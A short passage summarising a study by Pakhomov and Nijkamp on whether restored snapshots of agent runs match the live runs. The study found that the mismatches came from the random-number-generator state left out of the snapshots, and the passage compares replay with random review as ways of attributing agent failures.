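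Replay also assumes that the restored run matches the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in a simulator whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored them exactly as recorded and continued with a fixed program. The restored runs differed from the live ones in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The runs differed because the snapshots left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference.

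Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, so comparing copies wouldn't have revealed that restored runs can differ from live ones. Researchers can still fairly compare two actions tried from one restored state, but the result may not describe the run that failed. The final outcomes were the same in every case, so it isn't clear how much such differences matter when a language model chooses the actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers who use replay to report how often restored runs match live ones. Random review avoids this problem because it never restores a run.
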